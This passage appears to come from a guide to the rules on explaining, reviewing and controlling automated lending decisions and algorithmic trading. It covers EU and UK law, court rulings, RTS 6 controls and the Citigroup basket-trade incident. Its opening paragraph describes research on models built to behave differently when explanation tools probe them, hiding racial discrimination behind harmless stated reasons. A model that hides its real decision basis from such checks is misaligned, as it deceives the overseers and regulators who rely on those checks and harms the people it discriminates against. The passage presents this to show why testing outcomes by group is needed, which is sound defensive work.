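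A model can also be built to hide discrimination from explanation tools, which test it on artificial people like the mixtures in the table above. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that discriminated by race when the data looked like a real person's and used a harmless input otherwise. The tools often reported the harmless input as the reason. A lender is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows why a list of acceptable reasons is weak evidence that a model does not discriminate. Testing outcomes by group, as earlier sections describe, would catch such a model.

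The simplest way to test whether the stated reasons are faithful to the model is to change the inputs they refer to. The validator takes a sample of refused applicants, replaces the values behind the stated reasons with those of approved applicants, and counts how many refusals become approvals. If replacing randomly chosen inputs reverses about as many refusals, the stated reasons do not reflect how the model decides.

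### Apple Card

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

The Department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021) and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one is only an authorised user of the other's cards. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision customers had complained about.

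But Goldman Sachs had explained those decisions badly, and the Department criticised its customer service and lack of transparency. US notice rules would not have helped much. People who apply for a credit card usually don't request a particular limit, so a low one is probably not an adverse action, and a lender need not give reasons for it. Goldman Sachs could have volunteered the information that would have answered the complaints, for much less than the cost of a public investigation.

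### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision, unless the decision is authorised by a law that sets its own safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

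Lenders and credit agencies used to be able to shift responsibility for a refusal to each other. The agency said it only calculated a score, and the lender said a member of its staff had made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret.

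The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. OQ could therefore invoke Article 22 against SCHUFA directly. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. If it did, OQ was entitled to the safeguards and to information about the logic. If it did not, and no other exception applied, SCHUFA could not lawfully make such a decision.

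*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

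In the worked example, that would mean telling the applicant that debts at 24% of income would have led to approval. A US lender can comply by giving the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which doesn't tell the applicant how much is excessive. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

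### Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that its decisions are not *solely* automated. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since November, closes much of this loophole. It gives borrowers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a clerk approve each result.

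The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and mention any automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, so a lender needs to read the version in each country where it operates.

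Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give that right, so in lending it may matter most for mortgages where a person makes the final decision. It will probably have little effect before the rules for high-risk credit scoring start to apply in December 2027.

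### The British reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, inherited from the EU, with looser rules. Since February 2026, these have allowed solely automated decisions on nearly any lawful basis, including a lender's legitimate interests. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

A British lender can use software to refuse applicants without getting their consent to automated decisions or showing that automation is necessary for the contract. It must still tell them about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token check by an employee does not exempt it from these rules.

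For most refused applicants, the British rules differ little from the EU's in practice, because both provide review on request. The British change mainly removes the risk that the automated process itself is unlawful.

### Whether reviewers improve decisions

Lawmakers seem to assume that a person will catch the model's mistakes. Most of the evidence is discouraging.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. In an experiment reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), members of the public estimated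 the risk of loans and of releasing defendants before trial, and could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong.

Participants in such experiments are rarely professionals, so field studies are stronger evidence. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment at a car lender. Loans underwritten by the algorithm were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by staff, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm's advantage came from complicated loans, where human judgement might be expected to matter most.

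Some evidence suggests that people can improve on a model's decisions. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) randomly let some business lenders adjust an AI model's recommendations, and these lenders had better credit outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

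The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that reviewers help when they have information the model lacks. Appeals may therefore improve decisions more than routine overrides do, because a refused applicant can point out that a bankruptcy belongs to someone with the same name, or that a new job has doubled their income. None of these studies tested such appeals, so this is still a guess.

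### What makes a review real

European data protection authorities advise that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the score and the refusal has no basis for disagreeing, so they need the application, the credit file, the stated reasons and anything the applicant has added. If the workload allows, they should write down their own view before seeing the model's estimate.

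The time reviewers spend on each case is easy to check. A reviewer who closes 80 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of six minutes on each, which is hardly enough to read a credit file. Pay and targets matter too, because a reviewer whose manager counts every reversal as an error will stop reversing decisions.

The reversal rate is the most useful number, but it is ambiguous on its own. Suppose 300 refused applicants ask for a review and the lender reverses six decisions, or 2%. Either the model was nearly always right or the reviewers were rubber-stamping its decisions. The lender can find out by adding 50 files with known errors, such as another person's bankruptcy or an income with a missing digit, to the review queue. The low rate is reassuring if reviewers catch 45 of these errors, but if they catch only five, the review delays decisions and corrects few mistakes.

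A high reversal rate can also be a problem. If people approved on review default much more often than others just under the cut-off, the reviewers are probably giving in to the most persuasive complainants. This can also lead to discrimination, because people with more time or better English may argue their case better. A US lender that reverses 20% of refusals for White applicants and 10% for similar Black applicants has a disparate-treatment problem that its model did not cause. Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest's staff could override its models without written policies, so similar applicants got different results. A lender should therefore record a reason for every reversal and compare reversal rates between groups, as it does for the model's decisions.

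## Deciding whether a trade is automated and who answers for it

Real human involvement can take a credit refusal outside the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, but under trading law a trade usually counts as algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, even if a trader approved it. The firm then takes on extra duties.

The EU's MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. Those parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after it is submitted. The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to trading venues, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm orders, or process executed trades.

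In the UK, the FCA's glossary entry for *algorithmic trading* keeps this definition, and the PRA uses it in separate rules for banks. Trading counts as algorithmic even if an algorithm sets only one parameter of an order. In its February 2026 briefing to national supervisors, ESMA wrote that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, so a firm that claims not to use them should expect questions.

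### Five ways to buy 2,000 shares

Suppose a trader at an investment firm is buying 2,000 shares in a company at about €20 each.

A program alerts a trader that a price has fallen unusually far, and the trader decides to buy, types in the quantity and price, and sends the order. This is not algorithmic trading, because an algorithm that only draws a trader's attention to an opportunity does not count, provided the execution is not algorithmic either (ESMA, *Algorithmic trading*, 2017). If the trader instead hands the order to a program that splits it up, the trade becomes algorithmic. An alert that opens an order form with the price already filled in probably also makes the trade algorithmic, because the computer has proposed a parameter that the trader may simply accept.

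Suppose the program proposes buying 2,000 shares at €20.05 and the trader clicks to approve. This is algorithmic trading because the computer set the price and quantity.

In the third case, the trader sets the quantity and price, and a simple router picks the exchange with the best offer and sends the whole order there. This is not algorithmic trading, because the router chooses only the venue and leaves the order unchanged.

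A smart order router might instead split a 2,000-share order, sending 1,200 shares to one exchange and 800 to another. This changes the size of the order, so the trade is algorithmic. The trade is also algorithmic if the router sends all 2,000 shares to one exchange and, when only 1,500 trade, automatically redirects the other 500, as ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) explains. Vendors use the word "smart" loosely, so a reviewer should compare orders as they enter and leave the router.

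Finally, suppose a machine-learning model forecasts that a share price will rise and sends this signal to an execution algorithm, which buys the shares in small pieces. The execution alone makes the trade algorithmic. ESMA also counts the forecasting model as part of algorithmic trading, even though it never sends an order, because it influences the parameters that the execution algorithm sets. If the forecast only appeared on a trader's screen, it would be an alert. A firm can therefore bring a research model under the trading rules by connecting it to an execution system, possibly without the model's developers knowing.

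A firm that settled these questions years ago should check that the guidance it relied on is still current. In October 2026 ESMA removed or revised several published answers it considered outdated, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026). One of the deleted answers dealt with whether trading with a simple algorithm counts as automated. The 2026 briefing covers much of the same material and is the safer reference.

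### Why a click does not make a trade human

In ESMA's view, an order falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading only if people determine every parameter, because the definition exempts order processing only where the system determines none. Approving a price that a computer chose does not count as determining it, and ESMA rejects some firms' argument that requiring a trader to approve every order is more than "limited" human intervention.

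A weakness of ESMA's reading is that it gives very little effect to limited human intervention, which the FCA's glossary lists as a separate condition. Suppose a trader receives five proposed orders a day, spends ten minutes on each and changes the price of two. That looks like more than limited intervention, and a court could disagree with ESMA, whose briefing is not binding. The briefing does not apply in the UK, although the law firm Macfarlanes suggests in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that UK firms may find it helpful because their rules are similar.

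But most approvals are nothing like that. A trader who approves 2,400 orders in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. ESMA's view also fits the purpose of the rules, because a badly calculated price does the same damage to the market whether or not someone approved it. A firm that wants to treat approved orders as manual should at least be able to show how often its traders change or reject them.

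### What changes when a trade is algorithmic

RTS 6 applies to firms that trade algorithmically, while firms that trade by hand have more general duties under MiFID II and the market abuse rules.

| | Algorithmic trading | Manual trading |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying supervisors | The firm must notify its own supervisor and those of the trading venues it uses | No equivalent |
| Approval | A person chosen by senior management authorises each algorithm that leads to orders, and each substantial update | The firm sets its own decision-making procedures |
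| Limits on orders | RTS 6 lists the pre-trade controls | ESMA expects controls against mistaken orders but leaves their form to the firm |
| Monitoring | The trader and an independent risk function both watch trading in real time | The firm must regularly evaluate its controls |
| Compliance staff | Must have a general understanding of the algorithms and contact with whoever can shut them off | General competence requirements |
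| Market abuse | Automated surveillance of all the firm's orders | A duty to detect and report suspicious orders |
| Yearly review | Self-assessment and validation report | No fixed yearly report |

A firm that trades both manually and by algorithm does not have to apply the RTS 6 pre-trade controls to its manual orders. This exemption is hard to justify on grounds of market risk, since a trader who types 500,000 instead of 5,000 can do as much harm as a faulty program. ESMA's briefing came out of a review of pre-trade controls that it began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which started with a trader's input error. ESMA now calls it best practice for purely manual firms to meet the RTS 6 standard for these controls too.

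Once RTS 6 applies to a firm, its automated surveillance system must cover all of its trading, including orders entered by hand.

In the US, by contrast, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to apply risk controls to every order it sends there, whether a person or a program produced it.

### Tracing an order to a person or an algorithm

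Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order it has sent to a trading venue, and the trader, trading desk or client responsible. A supervisor will want this information if, for example, a burst of orders pushes a share price up by 4%.

The firm must also report its completed trades to the supervisor by the end of the next working day. In the report, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one that carried it out. Suppose a firm manages a pension fund's money with full discretion. If its forecasting model decides to buy and its execution program places the orders, field 57 contains the model's code and field 59 contains the program's. If a fund manager makes the decision, field 57 contains that person's identifier instead. If the pension fund decides for itself and uses the firm only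 as a broker, the firm leaves field 57 empty and reports the fund as the buyer.

FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires a firm to give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. The firm must also record the date and nature of each material change to its trading software, and who made and approved it. The identifier in a trade report should therefore lead to the right entry in the change log and to the name of the person who approved the change.

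Retraining can break that link. A firm that retrains its forecasting model every week but treats each round as minor may have no log entries and a single code for a model that now behaves quite differently. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A reviewer can check for this by comparing retraining dates with the dates in the log.

A trade reported under a trader's name may still be algorithmic. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm reports the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. A firm whose criteria favour people could report every order a trader approved under that trader's name, even though these orders still count as algorithmic, so the reviewer should read the criteria alongside the reports.

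Trade reports also leave out cancelled orders, which matter most when someone fakes demand. Trading venues keep separate records of all orders, including those never executed, and supervisors can ask for them.

The records are also of little use if the firm defines its strategies too broadly or too narrowly. ESMA describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour. Some firms may treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands, and in either case a supervisor will struggle to connect a suspicious pattern with the logic that caused it.

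ESMA plans to merge three EU reporting regimes. *Report once* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that critics expect little benefit from the reform. The reporting format may change, so a firm's procedures should describe the information it records as well as the field numbers.

### The people who must sign

RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise each algorithm but does not require that person to hold a licence. The UK goes further by requiring firms to certify at least once a year that certain staff are fit and proper for their jobs. This covers anyone who approves deploying a trading algorithm or making a material change to one, and anyone with significant responsibility for monitoring it or deciding whether it complies with the rules. Writing the code does not by itself require a certificate. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification regime out of statute and letting regulators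 design a lighter one, so firms should check the current version.

US rules focus on the people who design trading algorithms. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, requires member firms to register staff who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and staff who supervise that work day to day. They must pass an examination for securities traders, which mostly covers trading rules and practice. A junior programmer working under a registered designer does not normally need to register.

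Registration helps a firm identify a responsible designer, and the exam makes it harder for that person to claim not to know the trading rules. Passing is weak evidence that the algorithm works, since a careless programmer can also pass.

Responsibility also extends to the broker's chief executive, who must certify every year under the Market Access Rule that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The chief executive of a large broker cannot inspect every limit personally, so the certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it. The reviewer should ask which tests the chief executive relied on, what problems they revealed, and whether anyone fixed those problems before the chief executive signed.

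### Algorithms bought from someone else

A firm that buys or rents its trading algorithms remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, and must know enough about them, and hold enough documentation, to do so. If the vendor is neither based nor authorised in the EU, ESMA expects the EU firm to take sole responsibility.

If the firm cannot inspect or test everything itself, ESMA accepts that it can rely on a contract in which the vendor commits to meeting the technical requirements, but the firm remains ultimately responsible. The firm must also help set the pre-trade limits instead of accepting the vendor's defaults, because only the firm knows how much risk it wants to take.

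ESMA says the contract should give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend or stop the algorithm without asking the vendor. Without that power, a firm whose rented algorithm starts buying far too much might have to call the vendor's support desk to stop it. If the desk takes 20 minutes to answer and the algorithm buys €50,000 of shares a minute, the firm would have an unwanted position of €1 million and would struggle to justify it to its supervisor.

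A vendor's secrecy about its trading logic does not excuse the firm, and a reviewer should ask how the firm can know enough about the product. Even without the source code, the firm might have a reasonable answer if it knows which inputs the algorithm uses, knows which parameters the firm can change and within what limits, and has tested how the algorithm behaves in difficult markets.

If firm A just passes a client's order to firm B, whose algorithm executes it, only B is trading algorithmically, according to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016). If A's algorithm generates the order and B executes it, ESMA treats B as trading algorithmically and responsible for meeting RTS 6. B can therefore be responsible for an order from an algorithm it has never seen. A is also subject to the rules if it is an investment firm trading algorithmically. The two firms should agree in writing who tests, monitors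 and keeps records, but the agreement cannot transfer B's responsibility to A.

### Clients who trade through a firm's access

Direct electronic access lets a client send orders to an exchange under a firm's trading code. The client may be a hedge fund with fast algorithms of its own, but the exchange attributes the orders to the firm. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* prohibits firms from providing this access without effective controls and requires them to ensure that their clients comply with MiFID II and the exchange's rules. *Direct electronic access*, a chapter of RTS 6, requires written policies for meeting these obligations.

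If the client is an EU investment firm, it also answers to its own national supervisor, but this does not reduce the provider's responsibility. If the client is a fund that MiFID II does not cover, the provider alone answers for its compliance.

ESMA expects the provider to assess each client before giving it access, and to apply its own pre-trade controls to every order, separate from any that the client uses. Only the provider may change its controls. The provider needs separate controls because a hedge fund under pressure to trade has a reason to loosen its own limits.

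A provider should answer for its clients' strategies even when they keep them secret, because it chooses its clients, charges them for access and can cut them off, while the exchange has no contract with the hedge fund. The US rule rests on the same reasoning. It generally requires a broker's controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception that lets the broker allocate some of them to a client that is also a registered broker.

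### What a firm must be able to explain about its AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA derives its expectations for AI from two existing duties. First, compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Second, the firm must review its algorithms every year, so supervisors should check that the review covers AI.

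The conclusion about explainability goes further than the rule it relies on. A compliance officer can have a general understanding of a neural network without being able to say why it bought a particular share at 10:32. Shapley values, described in the previous section, could show which inputs mattered most for that decision, but they would be too slow and too uncertain to check thousands of orders a minute.

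A realistic explanation would cover the data the model uses, what it predicts, and which order parameters its output can change. It would also cover how often the firm retrains the model, when the model has behaved unexpectedly, and what limits apply whatever the model predicts. The limits matter most for a model nobody fully understands, because a price limit works even if the reason for the bad price is unknown.

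These explanations are for compliance staff and supervisors. Unlike most refused loan applicants, someone who sells shares to an algorithm has no right to know the reasons for its decision.

### Why trading AI is not high-risk under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that can threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It includes credit scoring but not trading. An algorithm that buys shares makes no decision about an individual's rights, and EU financial law already regulates the harm it can do to markets.

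ESMA points out that the list is subject to annual review, so this could change. But the Commission can only add uses within areas already on the list, and only if their risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is comparable with that of existing entries. Trading fits none of the areas well, so adding it would probably take new legislation.

Firms still have to look at what each system does. If a brokerage app uses a chatbot to help private investors place orders, the firm may have to make sure they know they are dealing with a machine, because the AI Act's transparency rules cover systems that interact directly with people. A broker that uses a model to decide how much an individual client may borrow to buy shares is assessing that person's creditworthiness, so the model would probably be high-risk even if the trading desk runs it.

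### What clients can expect to learn

Clients rely on duties that apply however a firm trades. In the EU, a firm must take sufficient steps to get the best possible result for a client's order and must give information that is fair, clear and not misleading. It must also prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and may rely on disclosing them only as a last resort. ESMA said in May 2024 that firms using AI in services for retail investors should be transparent about its role in investment decisions, but neither this statement nor the duties above give clients a right to see the algorithm.

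The EU has also banned the payments that trading firms make to brokers for sending them clients' orders, which removes one incentive for brokers to use routing algorithms that favour venues that are worse for the client. US brokers may still accept such payments if they disclose them.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, any conflict in which a predictive technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. For example, a trading app that earns money on every trade might use a model to learn which notifications make people trade most, raising its revenue whether or not its clients profit. US brokers must already act in a retail client's best interest when they recommend an investment, but a message saying that a share is "on the move" may not count as a recommendation. Supporters of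 the proposal argued that disclosure does little for people who cannot see how an app is influencing them.

Critics replied that existing duties were enough and that the proposal was far too broad. It covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which could have included an ordinary spreadsheet. The criticism of the definition was fair, but the SEC could have addressed it by narrowing the definition. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 together with 13 others, and said that any future rule on the subject would start with a new proposal.

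US firms can still face SEC charges for describing their AI falsely. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, published a framework for retail algorithmic trading in February 2025, and it has applied in full since April 2026. Brokers must get an exchange's approval for each algorithm they offer, and every order from one carries an identifier. The rules also distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and replicate, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden.

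A provider of a black-box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If it changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again and write a new report. These rules ensure that a product customers cannot check comes from a regulated provider, but they do not make the product less risky, and an investor can lose just as much by following a published strategy. The scheme is awkward for machine-learning products, since a model retrained weekly might need 52 new registrations a year if each retraining counts as a change of logic.

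## Testing and limiting trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers a trading algorithm from its first test to its shutdown. Its tests and limits mostly guard against accidents. Market abuse is harder to test for, especially in programs that learn their own strategies.

### From the test system to the market

Before a firm releases an execution algorithm, such as one that buys 500,000 shares for a pension fund in small child orders, it runs a conformance test against the exchange's system. The test checks that the algorithm interacts with the exchange's order matching as intended and reads the exchange's data correctly. For example, if the exchange rejects an order, the algorithm must not record the shares as bought. The firm repeats the test before any material update to the algorithm and whenever the exchange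 materially changes its systems.

A conformance test shows only that the two systems communicate correctly. The firm must also test how the algorithm behaves, in an environment separate from live trading. RTS 6 requires that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working effectively in stressed markets, but the firm chooses the test scenarios. For this algorithm, sensible scenarios would include an 8% price fall in five minutes, a frozen data feed and a morning with unusually low trading volume. If the algorithm tries to buy its planned 60,000 shares in a half hour when only 80,000 are traded, it will push up the price its client pays.

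Many tests of trading algorithms replay old market data. The recorded prices do not react to the algorithm's orders, so even a very aggressive program looks harmless. A simulator in which other traders respond is more informative, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how those traders behave. The file should state which kind of test the firm used.

The firm then moves to what RTS 6 calls controlled deployment, setting limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number of venues it sends orders to, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. It might start with the shares of five companies on one exchange and a maximum position of €200,000, then relax the limits after two weeks without problems.

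In August 2012, an old program started running on one of eight servers at the US broker Knight Capital because staff had failed to copy new code to it. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. A tight limit on the new release's total position would probably have stopped the trading within minutes.

### Twice the busiest moment

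Every year the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume in that period. The test also covers its controls, including the order limits and the emergency stop, which must work under the same load.

RTS 6 does not specify whether peak message volume is measured over a day or a second. Suppose a firm handled 90 million messages on its busiest day and 40,000 in its busiest second. Doubling the daily figure gives 180 million messages, an average of about 5,900 a second over 8.5 hours of trading. A system could pass a test at that rate and still fail at 40,000 messages a second, which the firm has already handled. The firm should therefore test at 80,000 messages a second.

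Testing at twice the trading volume is more complicated, because a trade passes through many systems between the order and the final bookkeeping. Under ESMA's 2026 briefing, evidence that gives reasonable assurance is acceptable. After a quiet half-year, twice the peak may be lower than the volumes in the last crisis, so a careful firm would also test against its record day.

### Five limits on every order

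RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls, and the firm chooses the numbers. The numbers below are possible settings for child orders of about 500 shares at €20 each.

| Control | Possible limit | A mistake it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 3% above or below the last price | A bid of €200 for a €20 share |
| Maximum order value | €50,000 | An order for 50,000 shares instead of 500 |
| Maximum order volume | 5,000 shares | An order for 2 million shares at €0.02, worth only €40,000 |
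| Maximum number of messages | 50 a second | A fault that places and cancels the same order thousands of times |
| Repeated execution throttle | 100 uses of the strategy in ten minutes, after which a designated employee must switch it back on | A program stuck in a loop |

ESMA allows a firm to omit a control that does not fit its trading or duplicates another, if the firm justifies the omission in its yearly self-assessment.

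Limits on single orders can miss an error in the total. Suppose a fault stops the algorithm from recording its purchases, so it keeps buying after it has all 500,000 shares. Each child order is normal, and the throttle in the table would let the algorithm buy about 2.5 million shares in a day. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order too, and to check that the running total of child orders never exceeds the parent order.

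### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then go ahead. ESMA considers that firms must have hard blocks to comply with RTS 6, and it strongly recommends soft blocks set at lower levels. The firm in the example might warn at €30,000 and block at €50,000.

A limit that a trader or the trading desk can lift does not count as a hard block. Traders must also not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a €60,000 order in two. Changing the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. However, RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. A reviewer can check these controls by asking a trader to try to get a blocked order through the test system.

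Soft blocks are only useful if traders read the warnings. ESMA recommends making the trader do something active to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. The threshold that triggers a warning also matters, because a trader who gets 200 warnings a day will soon stop reading them.

### Watching live trading and stopping it

The trader and independent risk staff who monitor an algorithm's live trading rely on automatic alerts, which the firm's systems must raise within five seconds of a relevant event. In November, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that failures at wholesale banks had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

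The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The switch cannot undo completed trades. If an arbitrage algorithm has bought shares in Paris and not yet sold the matching shares in Frankfurt, cancelling its orders leaves the firm exposed to a fall in the share price. RTS 6 therefore requires the firm to have a plan for managing outstanding positions and shutting down without disrupting the market, and to test that plan every year. A useful drill measures how long staff take to cancel orders after an alert.

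### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

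The trader checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Because the basket exceeded $100 million, one soft warning should have shown its total value, but without market data it showed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

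The order then went to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The FCA's rounded figures show what stopped most of it:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
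| Suspended by the execution system after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, 14 minutes after entering it. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and the firm lost $48 million.

The hard blocks limited each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares, but none limited the basket as a whole. The value limit alone would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach nearly $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that one in London would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made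 markets volatile, and never reviewed it. The warning without a total points to another design flaw, because a control that can't do its calculation should stop the order.

Monitoring also failed. The desk that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its stand-ins, who were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling, did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A separate team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It was the trader who noticed at 09:07 that the firm's position looked wrong, and cancelling the order took several attempts.

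The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after settlement discounts. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Entering one absurd basket in a test copy of the linked systems could have exposed the missing limit. Earlier warnings included an incident in May 2018, when an exchange rejected both halves of a client's matched purchase and sale as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase, overlooked the rejected sale until the auction had closed, and lost $2.7 million. The monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size, so the most important ones did not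 stand out.

### When retraining makes a new algorithm

Citigroup's missing limit was there for years and anyone could have found it. A learning system can change after it has passed every test. RTS 6 requires a new test after a substantial change, and ESMA defines this as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It suggests that firms consider retesting after these changes:

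| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity |
| Execution | Order types, the way it splits orders, or routing |
| Scope | A new instrument, venue or asset class |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alert triggers or the kill switch |
| Outside dependencies | A new vendor, data feed or form of access |
| Learning components | Retraining or modifying them |

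The last row is difficult for firms that retrain often. Suppose a firm tested its model when it accounted for 5% of trading in a share. The firm retrains the model every week, and each time the model trades 2% more than the week before. If the firm retests only after a change of 10%, no single week's change triggers a retest. After a year the model trades 2.8 times as much as the tested version, or 14% of trading in the share, and the firm has not tested its effect on prices at that size.

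ESMA tells firms to manage this risk without prescribing a method. The simplest is to compare each new version with the last version that passed a full test. In the example, the total change passes 10% in the fifth week. The firm can run both versions through the same simulated markets, including stressed ones, and compare trading volume, cancellation rates and largest positions. The choice of measures is a weak point, because a new version can have the same average volume as the old one but trade much more aggressively when prices fall.

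A model that learns continuously while it trades has no separate versions to compare. A firm could freeze the model during trading hours, let it learn overnight, and release the new version only if it passes an automatic comparison with the previous one. The model would then adapt more slowly, and fast adaptation may be why the firm wanted continuous learning.

### Looking for market abuse

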